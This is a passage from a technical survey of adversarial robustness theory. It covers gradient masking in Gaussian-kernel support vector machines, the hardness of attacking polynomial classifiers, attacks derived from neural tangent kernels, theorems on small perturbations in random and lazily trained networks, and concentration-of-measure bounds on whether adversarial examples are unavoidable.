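Taking the ratio as an estimate of robustness would make the classifier with the narrowest kernel seem almost invulnerable. DeepFool's first step is as long as the ratio, so at γ = 10 it would move the input about 1,100 units. Plain gradient descent can instead move the input too little. With a step size of 0.1, its first step moves the input by 0.07 at γ = 1 and by 7 × 10⁻⁴³ at γ = 100.

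Normalised steps solve both problems. The gradient is negative in all three cases, so an attack that uses only its sign moves to the right at a constant pace. With steps of 0.05, it passes the boundary at the eleventh step whatever the value of γ. FGSM, PGD with sign steps, and Biggio and colleagues' unit-length method all take steps whose size does not depend on the gradient's magnitude.

Attacks that use only the gradient's sign or direction still need a nonzero gradient, and computers round very small numbers to zero (underflow). In single precision, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and some software replaces anything below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, including the gradient at γ = 100. Double precision goes down to about 10⁻³²⁴, which is small enough for γ = 100 but not for γ = 800. Once the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, and scaling it to length 1 means dividing zero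 by zero.

For images, kernel values round to zero at much smaller values of γ, because the squared distances are larger. If two images are 10 apart in ℓ2, as MNIST digits often are, their kernel value is exp(−100γ), which rounds to zero in single precision at γ = 1.1 and in double precision at γ = 8. Subtracting the smallest squared distance from every squared distance before computing the exponentials partly avoids the problem, and it rescales the gradient without changing its direction. But terms far smaller than the largest one still disappear in the sum, because double precision keeps only about 16 digits.

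The gradient may also be large and point the wrong way. If the attack starts at x = −0.01 instead of 0, the first exponential falls off to the left. For γ above about 4.5, its slope outweighs that of the second exponential, so the attack moves left, away from the boundary. The score shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Normalising the steps makes their length constant but doesn't correct their direction.

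Random restarts would soon solve this in one dimension, where any start between 0 and 1 leads the attack to the right, but they hardly help in 784 dimensions. If one training point is at the origin and the other is one unit away along the first axis, the boundary is a flat surface, still 0.5 from the origin. With a narrow kernel, an attack that starts at a random point near the origin moves straight outwards in its starting direction. That direction typically has a component of only 1/28 along the first axis, so the attack would have to travel about 14 units to reach the boundary.

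Biggio and colleagues' density term can help here, because its width h doesn't depend on the classifier's γ. For example, if the term uses squared distance, h is 1, and the only legitimate example is at x = 1, then the term's gradient at x = 0 is −0.74λ, even if γ = 100.

### Narrow kernels on digits and spam

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often these failures occur on real data. They trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels on pairs of digits from MNIST, on pairs from USPS (scans of handwritten digits from envelopes, with d = 256) and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. They then attacked test inputs by descending the score, and counted an attack as successful if it flipped the answer within 30 steps. For the MNIST digits 3 and 4, they found:

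| γ | Test accuracy | 3s flipped | 4s flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The same attack always succeeded against linear support vector machines. On USPS, the share of 1s that it turned into 0s fell from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 8% at γ = 0.06. The decline was more gradual on Spambase, where the share of spam that got through fell from 42% at γ = 0.2 to 13% at γ = 100. Han and Rubinstein describe these drops as phase transitions and conclude that a well-chosen γ can make a classifier much more robust to this attack without making it less accurate.

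Small gradients alone can't explain the drops, because Han and Rubinstein scaled each step so that the pixel with the largest gradient moved by 5 to 10 grey levels at first and by more later. Over 30 steps, these moves total more than twice the range from black to white. Unless underflow reduced the gradients to zero, the failed attacks must have gone in unhelpful directions, as in the example that starts at −0.01.

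They also looked for a way to predict vulnerability without running an attack. For each support vector of one class, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class, then calculated the share of these distances that were at most 2/√γ. At that distance, the kernel value is exp(−4), or about 0.02. If the classes are further apart than this, both classes' kernel values are close to zero in the gap between them, and gradient descent can get stuck there. For the 3s, the share within 2/√γ was 100% at γ = 0.025, 62% at γ = 0.05 and 0.3% at γ = 0.125, roughly in line with the attack's success rates.

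The prediction was much worse in other cases. For the 1s in USPS at γ = 0.06, the share was 98%, but only 8% of attacks succeeded. For the MNIST 5s against 7s at γ = 0.1, the share was 0.2%, but 42% of attacks succeeded. The measure also predicts the success of one attack, not the distance to the boundary.

In the same paper, Han and Rubinstein introduce a second attack, which lowers the ratio of the highest class score f₁ to the second-highest f₂. On MNIST's ten classes, with a narrow kernel (γ = 0.5), ordinary gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of test images. Descending the ratio succeeded on all of them, with an average ℓ1 perturbation of about 18. The same attack on linear machines needed an average perturbation of about 20, so the narrow-kernel classifier was no harder to fool when the attack descended the ratio.

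The reason is easiest to see in logarithms. If both scores are positive, the gradient of f₁/f₂ has the same direction as the gradient of log f₁ − log f₂. In the two-point example, suppose the two classes have scores exp(−γx²) and exp(−γ(x − 1)²). Taking logarithms removes the exponentials that made the gradients vanish, and the difference becomes γ(1 − 2x), which slopes towards the boundary at the same rate everywhere.

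The method fails when the scores have the wrong signs. On USPS, where the second-highest score was always negative, it succeeded on only 71% of images, though this was still better than the 38% for ordinary descent. It can't be used on a two-class machine with scores f and −f, because their ratio is always −1. Han and Rubinstein therefore did not test the low success rates in the table with a stronger attack. One could adapt the idea by splitting a two-class score into the sums of its positive and negative terms and comparing the logarithms of the two sums.

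The ten-class experiment is strong evidence that a narrow kernel can make a classifier hard to attack without making it robust, which researchers call gradient masking. It doesn't show that γ has no effect on the true distance to the boundary. If we subtract 0.1 from the two-point score at γ = 100, the positive region shrinks to the points within 0.15 of x = 0. An input at x = 0 is now much closer to the boundary than before, and a step of more than 0.15 in either direction flips it. An input at x = 1 is now farther from the boundary, at a distance of 0.85. The gradient at x = 0 is still −7 × 10⁻⁴², so it doesn't reflect either change.

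### How hard the search can be

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers whose scores are polynomials in the input's coordinates, as they are with a polynomial kernel. To lower such a score, an attacker must minimise a polynomial over the cube of allowed perturbations, which can remain difficult even with better gradients.

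For degree 1, a single FGSM step minimises the score exactly within an ℓ∞ limit. For degree 2, the score contains products such as x₁x₂, so the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others change. If there are no squared terms, the minimum lies at a corner of the cube, and for d = 784 the cube has about 10²³⁶ corners. The problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve many famous problems that have no known efficient method. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the scores that training produces may be easier to minimise. The difficulty also depends on the norm, since efficient methods exist for minimising a quadratic score under an ℓ2 limit.

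Awasthi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that approximately solves the degree-2 problem. It replaces each unknown change δᵢ with a vector of length at most ε, and each product δᵢδⱼ with the inner product of two such vectors. The new problem is convex and includes every real perturbation as a special case, so if even its best solution can't flip the answer, no adversarial example exists within ε. A failed gradient attack doesn't prove this. Otherwise, if the best solution does flip the answer, the algorithm uses random numbers to turn the vectors back into single coordinates. With a few repetitions, it very probably finds a perturbation that flips the answer, though its size may exceed ε by a factor of up to a constant times √(log d).

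The difficulty of checking whether a classifier is robust doesn't by itself show that learning a robust one is hard, because a learner can choose its classifier and may be able to avoid those that are hard to check. If the training data consisted of a single point, for instance, a classifier that always gives the same answer would be perfectly robust. Awasthi and colleagues ruled this out by starting from a hard polynomial and constructing about d² labelled points such that any degree-2 classifier robust on them must be close to that polynomial. A learner that could always find a robust classifier when one exists would then also solve the hard optimisation problem.

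Requiring robustness therefore makes learning computationally harder. A learner can efficiently find a degree-2 classifier that fits unperturbed data, if one exists. Under standard assumptions, however, no efficient learner can guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at the full budget ε, even when a classifier with that robustness exists.

Awasthi and colleagues' learner uses attacks to guarantee robustness at a budget smaller by a factor of order √(log d). The score is linear in the polynomial's coefficients, so every perturbed training point puts a linear condition on them. There are infinitely many such conditions, but the learner only has to run the attack on its current classifier, add a condition that the classifier violates, and repeat. For linear classifiers, where the attack is exact, the budget is not reduced. The hardness results don't cover the Gaussian kernel, whose score isn't a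 polynomial.

### Attacks computed from a neural tangent kernel

An attacker may be able to fool a wide neural network in the lazy regime by attacking the kernel classifier that it resembles. This classifier uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by taking the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at each input, then computing the inner product of the two gradients. As the width goes to infinity, this kernel stays constant during training. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the known formula for the trained network's average output, a kernel score Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) whose coefficients depend only on the training data, the learning rate and the length of training. They differentiated this score with respect to x and took one FGSM step. The attacker needs the training data and the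 network's architecture, but not its weights or any of its outputs.

The experiments tested the attack on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. The tasks were classifying all ten MNIST digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and distinguishing cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Throughout training, the gradients from the kernel and the network pointed in very similar directions. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as those computed from the network itself, and by the end of training both reduced it to 0%.

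One step was enough here, and the form of the kernel helps to explain why the gradient didn't vanish. For these networks,

K(x, z) = (½ − θ/2π) x·z,

where θ is the angle between x and z. If x doubles in length, the angle stays the same and the score doubles. For any score that scales in this way, f(x) = x·∇f(x), so the ℓ2 score-to-gradient ratio is at most the length of x. A high score with a gradient of 10⁻⁴², as in the two-point example, is impossible.

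Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's score into a sum of simpler functions, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values between training points. The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under attack. Many of the others predicted the class well on clean inputs but failed on perturbed ones. Training fits the functions with large eigenvalues first. Consistent with this, the gradients showed recognisable image structure early in training and resembled noise later.

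The close match between kernel and network depends on keeping the network in the lazy regime. To do this, Tsilivis and Kempe used very wide networks, a small learning rate and an output layer with fixed weights. They also subtracted each network's initial output before comparing it with the kernel. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under more usual conditions, the kernel changed considerably during training, so an attacker could no longer rely on the initial kernel.

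## Whether inputs must be assumed to lie near the boundary

A linear classifier has an adversarial perturbation of size ε at an input x exactly when its score f(x) and weights w satisfy |f(x)| ≤ ε‖w‖∗, which means that x lies within ε of the boundary. Any theorem that guarantees small attacks on linear classifiers therefore implies that inputs lie near the boundary, but theorems differ in whether they assume this or prove it. Sutton and colleagues assume it in their model of two overlapping balls by placing the centres close together. Other theorems derive it from how the classifier got its weights, without restricting where the inputs lie.

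### When one gradient step flips the answer

With a curved boundary, an input can lie near the boundary and still resist a single gradient step, because the gradient changes along the way. Suppose that f(x) is positive, write g for the gradient at x, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, so that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − z‖₂.

An attacker moves x a distance s against g. After a distance t, the score is still falling at a rate of at least ‖g‖₂ − Lt. Adding up these rates from 0 to s gives

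f(x − s g/‖g‖₂) ≤ f(x) − s‖g‖₂ + Ls²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = ‖g‖₂/L, where it equals f(x) − ‖g‖₂²/(2L). One step therefore brings the score to zero or below if

‖∇f(x)‖₂² ≥ 2L|f(x)|.

For a negative score, the attacker steps along g instead. The shortest step that this argument guarantees has length

s = 2|f(x)| / (‖g‖₂ + √(‖g‖₂² − 2L|f(x)|)).

If L is zero, this is the score-to-gradient ratio, |f(x)|/‖g‖₂. It rises to twice that ratio when the two sides of the condition are equal. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, because the score can't fall faster than ‖g‖₂ + Lt. If the condition holds, the distance is between 0.83 and 2 times the ratio, so the ratio is a reliable measure of robustness.

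For the score x₁x₂, L is 1. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the squared gradient norm is 0.29 and 2L|f(x)| is 0.2, so the condition holds. The guaranteed step has length 0.24, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.2. At (0.5, 0.5), these two quantities in the condition are equal, and the step touches the boundary at the origin without crossing it.

The condition fails for the two-point Gaussian classifier with γ = 10. At x = 0, the squared gradient is less than a millionth, while 2L|f(x)| is at least 40. The boundary is still only 0.5 away, so the condition, though sufficient for a small attack, is not necessary.

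In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues replace L with the largest change in the gradient within reach of the step. This version also covers scores with kinks, which have no finite L. To prove that a small attack exists, it is enough to show that the score is not too large, the gradient is not too small, and the gradient hardly changes near the input.

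### Random weights

If the weights are random, all three conditions hold for almost any input. A linear classifier whose weights are independent of the input has a typical boundary distance of ‖x‖₂/√d, as shown in the scaling table. If b = 0, d = 784 and we draw every weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the boundary passes within a distance of about 3 from any fixed input of length 28 in 99.7% of draws.

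*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for random networks of rectified linear units (ReLU). The attack uses gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For an input of length √d, the score is very probably at most √(log d), and the gradient norm stays above a constant throughout a ball whose radius is of order √(log d). The score therefore falls steadily along the path and crosses zero inside the ball.

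The gradient could vanish if the path switched off too many units, since a unit with a negative input outputs zero. But over such a short path, only about log d of the clearly active units in a layer can switch off. Daniely and Schacham also require each layer to be much narrower than the one before. With high probability, such a layer still transmits changes when some of its inputs are zero. The theorem holds for each fixed input, so it also holds for most inputs from any distribution.

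They also attacked trained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The networks had depths from 2 to 8 and classified MNIST digits as even or odd. Every image was scaled to length 28, and for most of the 1,000 images attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

Bubeck and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, whose score is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x).

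Here N is the width (the number of hidden units), wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, ψ is the activation function, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. With inputs of length √d and weights of variance 1/d, the score and the gradient norm are both typically about 1. For smooth ψ, L is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. In any fixed direction, a weight vector has a component of about 1/√d, so each unit adds a term of about 1/d to the curvature. The random signs and the factor 1/√N keep the sum at about 1/d. In the worst direction, the curvature is about √d times larger, or about 1/√d.

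The one-step condition then amounts to 1 ≥ 2/√d, up to constants and logarithms, so it holds when d is large. The step has length about 1, which is ‖x‖₂/√d, and changes a typical coordinate by about 1/√d. For ReLU networks, the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ can also replace the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so one perturbation and its negative can work for many inputs.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to deeper networks. They also found that it can fail if the depth grows as a large enough power of d, because a random ReLU network may then compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, and their result includes the infinitely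 wide limit of an untrained network. They show only that the score is almost linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry argument for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Each position holds a vector of channel values, such as the red, green and blue of a pixel. Applying one rotation to all these vectors has the same effect as drawing a new random first layer. If the activation is an odd function, half of all rotations give a positive score and half a negative one. In high dimension, any set containing half of all rotations has a member close to almost every rotation, so a slight rotation usually flips the classification. The argument gives no method for finding that rotation, and in the worst case it guarantees only an adversarial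 example within a distance of about ‖x‖₂ divided by the square root of the number of channels, which is little help for a photograph with three channels.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about ‖x‖₂/√d, where d is the number of values in the input, and showed that one gradient step suffices. Their proof sketch combines the three conditions. With high probability, the score is at most a, the gradient norm at x is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient norm therefore stays at least 2C/3 within that distance, so gradient flow of length 2a/C lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a.

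| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main limits | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth; each layer much narrower than the last | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | subexponential width; for ReLU, between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24) | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth; no layer exponentially wider than another | one step |
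| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, many activations | fixed depth; no upper limit on width | one step |
| Daniely | convolutional | fixed depth for ReLU; distance depends on the channels | existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activations | fixed depth; enough channels, and not too many more from layer to layer | one step |

All these theorems concern networks at the start of training, whose answers have nothing to do with the true classes.

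### Networks trained in the lazy regime

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that training doesn't remove the vulnerability of a random network if the weights hardly move. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of N units and fixed output weights. Inputs have length 1 and starting weights have variance 1, so the gradient norm is now about √d, and an attack of length 1/√d has the same relative size as before. They define the lazy regime as one in which every unit's weight vector ends within C₀/√N of its starting point, for some constant C₀.

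Such a small movement of the weights can still change the network's classifications. Each unit's output changes by at most C₀/√N, so the score, which is the sum of N outputs divided by √N, changes by at most C₀. The starting score is of order 1, so this change can be enough for accurate classification. The score's gradient with respect to the input changes much less in relative terms, because moving the weights shifts it directly by at most C₀ and only about √N of the units switch on or off. For large d, the gradient norm stays above √d/4, and one gradient step of order 1/√d flips the classification.

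The result holds simultaneously for every network in the lazy regime, however it was trained, including by adversarial training. It also holds for any distribution of unit-length inputs, and gives a robust error of at least 0.9 for perturbations of size about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The 0.9 bound follows from an averaging argument. If the attack fails on any given input with probability at most 1% over the random starting weights, then the expected share of inputs on which it fails is at most 1%, so the chance that it fails on more than 10% of inputs is at most 10%.

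However, the constants are large. For a failure probability of 1% and C₀ = 10, Wang and colleagues' bounds on the score and gradient allow a score-to-gradient ratio of up to 58/√d, which is about twice the length of the input when d = 784.

The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. With these constants set to 1, the lower limit at d = 784 is 8.8 million units and the upper limit is 141, so no width qualifies. Some widths qualify once d reaches about 3 million.

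Guarantees that training stays lazy can also require very wide networks. The guarantee in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026), which covers networks with one hidden layer, requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ hidden units even for small examples.

Wang and colleagues' experiments nevertheless followed the predicted pattern at ordinary sizes. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to separate 0s from 1s in MNIST, reducing the images to dimensions between 25 and 784. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The smallest one-step perturbation that changed a network's classification, relative to the input's norm, shrank roughly as 1/√d as the input dimension d grew.

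They then used adversarial training, returning the weights to the lazy region after each step. At a width of 1,000, robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero once the budget slightly exceeded 5/√d, which is 0.18 for d = 784. Letting the weights move further made the networks much more robust. At d = 784 and a budget of 0.2, networks whose weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√N resisted every PGD attack, though a stronger attack might still have succeeded.

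The upper limit on width excludes the exact neural tangent kernel, which describes a trained network only when N goes to infinity with d fixed. Montanari and Wu removed this upper limit for untrained networks, but their theorem doesn't cover the effect of training.

### A lower bound for kernel classifiers

For kernel classifiers, a bound in the opposite direction shows how close the boundary can be. With a Gaussian kernel, the limit that the RKHS norm ‖f‖ puts on changes in the score becomes

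|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2 exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²)).

Since 1 − exp(−u) is never more than u, the square root is at most √(2γ)‖x − z‖₂. If z lies on the boundary, then f(z) = 0, and therefore

‖x − z‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / (‖f‖√(2γ)).

No attack can be shorter than this. The constant b cancels in the difference, so the bound holds for support vector machines too.

For the two-point classifier, the guaranteed distance at x = 0 is 0.40 for γ = 1, 0.16 for γ = 10 and 0.05 for γ = 100, while the true distance is always 0.5. As γ approaches zero, the guaranteed distance approaches 0.5. Unlike the score-to-gradient ratio, it never exceeds the true distance.

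The formula doesn't contain d, but ‖f‖ depends on the data. If two training points a distance r apart have scores of +1 and −1, the same inequality requires ‖f‖ to be at least 2/(r√(2γ)). So ‖f‖ can be small only if the classifier doesn't have to separate nearby points with opposite labels. In effect, the bound replaces an assumption about distance in input space with one about the norm. When b = 0, |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖, so the guarantee never exceeds 1/√(2γ). It can grow as fast as the length of the images only if γ shrinks as d grows.

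The bound is loose because it assumes the score is as steep as its norm permits. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) compares the norm's upper bound on the gradient with an estimate from gradients at randomly chosen inputs and finds the estimate much lower, but the estimate doesn't cover every input. Hein and Andriushchenko keep the guarantee by bounding the gradient only within a ball around x, treating each training point's term separately. In the two-point example with γ = 10, the steepest gradient near x = 0 is 2.75 and the score is 1.00, so the boundary must be at least 0.36 away, more than twice the distance the norm guarantees.

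*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for several classes. Suppose a perturbation of ℓp size ε changes the vector of class scores by at most Kε in the same norm. The gap between any two class scores then changes by at most 2^(1/q)Kε, where ℓq is the dual norm, so the prediction stays the same if the top score leads every other by more than this amount. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the reasoning from single inputs to the expected error under attack, using the RKHS norm and the scores on the training set. This norm is hard to estimate for neural networks, which limits the value of the guarantee. Yadav and colleagues measured greater robustness in kernel classifiers than in ordinarily trained networks, but they say there is still no theory comparing the two input by input.

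### Where the lazy network's weakness comes from

The lower bound helps show where the weakness that Wang and colleagues proved comes from. In the lazy regime, the weights together move an ℓ2 distance of at most C₀. In the limit of infinite width, training therefore adds a kernel score with an RKHS norm of at most C₀.

For this network's kernel, (½ − θ/2π) x·z, the feature vectors of two unit inputs at a small angle θ are about √(θ/π) apart. An attack of length 1/√d turns the input by at most about 1/√d radians, so it changes the trained part by at most about C₀/√(π√d), which tends to zero as d grows. The attack must therefore succeed through the random starting score, which keeps its steep gradient throughout training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robustness improved when the weights could move further, which fits this explanation. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks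 in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) likewise concludes that lazy training can worsen robustness because of badly scaled random starting weights.

Programmers can cancel the starting score with mirror initialisation. They give two copies of a network the same starting weights and use the difference of their outputs. At the start, this difference is zero for every input, so its gradient is zero too. Wang and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, because it requires independent random signs. In the infinitely wide limit, only the trained kernel score remains. If such a network has C₀ = 10 and gives an input a score of 1, an attacker has to turn the input by at least 0.03 radians, whatever the dimension. Changing the input's length doesn't change the sign of the score. For d = 784, 1/√d is 0.036, so the guarantee of 0.03 is an improvement only in higher dimensions. It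 also depends on C₀ staying constant as d grows.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse infinitely wide networks with mirror initialisation. Their task is to predict a number from noisy training data, and they measure the worst squared error within an ℓ2 distance r of each input. If the true function has smoothness s of at least 1, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

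r² + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

up to constants, where n is the number of training points. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the true function itself can change within the distance r. A network that stops training early enough achieves this rate. One that trains until it fits every noisy value exactly becomes so sensitive that its worst-case error grows without limit. The kernel itself therefore doesn't make small attacks inevitable. However, the analysis holds d fixed and doesn't show how the constants change with dimension.

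### Two clusters far apart

High dimension and accurate classification also do not guarantee that small attacks exist. Suppose one centre has every coordinate equal to +1, another has every coordinate equal to −1, and every input lies within distance 1 of one of them. The centres are 2√d apart, which is 56 for d = 784. Every input is then at least 27 from the flat boundary halfway between the centres, so the maximum-margin linear classifier has a training margin of at least 27. A new input is within 2 of any training point from its own cluster, so it is at least 25 from that classifier's boundary, while its own length is about 28. As d grows, the smallest attack stays close to the full length of the input.

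A Gaussian kernel gives a similar result if γ = 1/d. Suppose there is one training point at each centre, with equal and opposite coefficients and b = 0. For d = 784, the RKHS bound guarantees that each centre is at least 14 from the decision boundary, and the true distance is 28. Both the bound and the true distance grow as √d.

Well-separated data do not protect every classifier, though. If we tilt the weight vector by 87° from the line between the centres, the classifier still gets every input right, but the boundary passes within 0.5 to 2.5 of the inputs, depending on their positions in the clusters. A lazy network that starts from independent random weights can be just as fragile. Suppose we scale the inputs to length 1 and a network of suitable width classifies them all correctly. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, if d is large enough, at least 90% of the inputs are very probably vulnerable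 to attacks of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The maximum-margin classifier's boundary is at a distance close to 1 from the inputs.

### Which assumptions can be dropped

Theorems about the random networks in the table and the lazy networks that Wang and colleagues studied need not assume that inputs lie near the boundary or that the classes are close together. They instead need strong assumptions about the weights, which must be random or stay very close to their random initial values. The lazy-regime theorem also requires the network's width to fall within a range that is empty at the dimension of MNIST.

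The analysis of trained linear and kernel classifiers doesn't require a random starting score. The two-cluster example rules out a general theorem that all accurate classifiers of these kinds are vulnerable. For a particular linear classifier, an attacker can compute the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖∗, without assuming anything about the margin. A result that distances are small for a whole family of linear classifiers has to rely on a property of the data, as Fawzi and colleagues' bound does when the class means are close, or on poorly aligned weights. For a Gaussian kernel with fixed γ, the perturbation needed to change the classification can shrink towards zero as d grows only if |f(x)|/‖f‖ does too.

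## Whether high-dimensional data make attacks unavoidable

The theorems on random and lazy networks derive small attacks from the weights, while others derive them from the data and hold for every classifier, including linear and kernel classifiers. These other theorems use concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half the space.

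### Why most points lie near any half of the space

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a band reaching 0.1 below the equator together cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 784 dimensions, they cover 99.7%, because a random point's coordinate along any axis is typically about 1/28. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere has the least surface within 0.1 of it of any set that covers half the sphere.

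Now suppose a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to some class. The other classes cover at least half, so nearly every point in that class is within 0.1 of a point assigned to a different class. A linear classifier with b = 0 divides the sphere into two hemispheres, and no other classifier that gives each of two classes half the sphere leaves more points safe from perturbations of size 0.1.

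### The bound for images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this argument to images whose pixels range from 0 to 1, which fill a d-dimensional cube of volume 1. Their bound depends on U, the peak density of a class. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a region of volume v has U = 1/v. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. With two classes, at least one qualifies. A random image from this class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different answer, with probability at least

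1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof starts from Gaussian vectors, whose coordinates are independent with variance 1. Replacing each coordinate z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, gives a point distributed uniformly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this step shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5.

For Gaussian vectors, the sets with the smallest surroundings are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. A set with probability ½, together with everything within a distance t of it, therefore has probability at least Φ(t). In the cube, this means that at least Φ(√(2π)ε) of the volume lies within ε of the images with other answers. The safe volume that remains is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and the class has at most U times that much probability there. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh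 Goradel and colleagues corrected it to π from the proof.)

If each of two classes is spread evenly over half the cube, then U = 2, and at least 98.6% of the images in a qualifying class are misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of a point the classifier labels differently. This distance doesn't depend on d, whereas a random image has length 16 for d = 784 and 224 for d = 150,528. A similar bound covers attacks that change only a few pixels. For U = 2 and d = 784, changing at most 59 pixels is enough for 95% of the images.

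The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. If the images fill the cube evenly and a linear classifier checks only whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5, 20% of the images lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from its boundary, whatever the dimension. A sharper form of the theorem's bound already guarantees 19.8%, so the bound can't be improved much.

The theorem also counts perturbations that change the true class, so even a perfect classifier can count as vulnerable. The bound may then reflect only how close together the classes are.

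### Why the bound fails for localised classes

The bound is useful only if U is small. Suppose every pixel in a class of dark images is between 0 and 0.5. The class then fits in a region of volume 2⁻ᵈ, so U is at least 2ᵈ, or about 10²³⁶ for d = 784. The bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 13, which amounts to changing every pixel by nearly half its full range.

More generally, if a class fits in a volume of exp(−λd), then U is at least exp(λd), and the bound is vacuous until ε exceeds about √(λd/π). For a fixed λ, this threshold grows as fast as the images' Euclidean norm. Classes that lie on a lower-dimensional surface have zero volume, so U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to such images to give the class volume before applying the theorem. However, with noise of up to 0.1 either way in each pixel, U can still be as high as 5ᵈ.

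Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. They proved that when images are enlarged by copying pixels, the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the images' ℓ2 length. In their experiments, neural networks were much easier to attack on CIFAR-10 photographs (d = 3,072) than on enlarged MNIST digits (d = 3,136), with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in the photographs than in the digits, so the photograph classes probably have a lower peak density.

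### Bounds that start from existing errors

Another version of the argument assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes and concerns the distance from a typical input to the nearest misclassified one. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied the geometry of two classes on concentric high-dimensional spheres. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues then proved a general result for the error-region definition, under which an attack must make the classifier wrong about the perturbed input. The result covers every imperfect classifier and every data distribution with strong enough concentration of measure, including the uniform distribution on the cube.

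Gaussian inputs give the simplest formula. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains why half-spaces are again the extreme case. If a classifier's error rate is p, the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε).

With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on d, but the length of a typical input grows with d and is 28 when d = 784. The distances therefore become smaller relative to the inputs as d increases. To keep half of all inputs more than 5 away from any error, a classifier would need an error rate below 3 in 10 million.

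Like Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, this version needs data spread out in many directions. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) cite people as a practical counterexample to the claim that attacks are unavoidable. A person may mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, but small ℓ2 perturbations rarely affect human judgement.

### When a robust classifier exists

Pal and colleagues asked what properties the data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localised" instead, because concentration of measure is almost the opposite and is strongest for evenly spread data.

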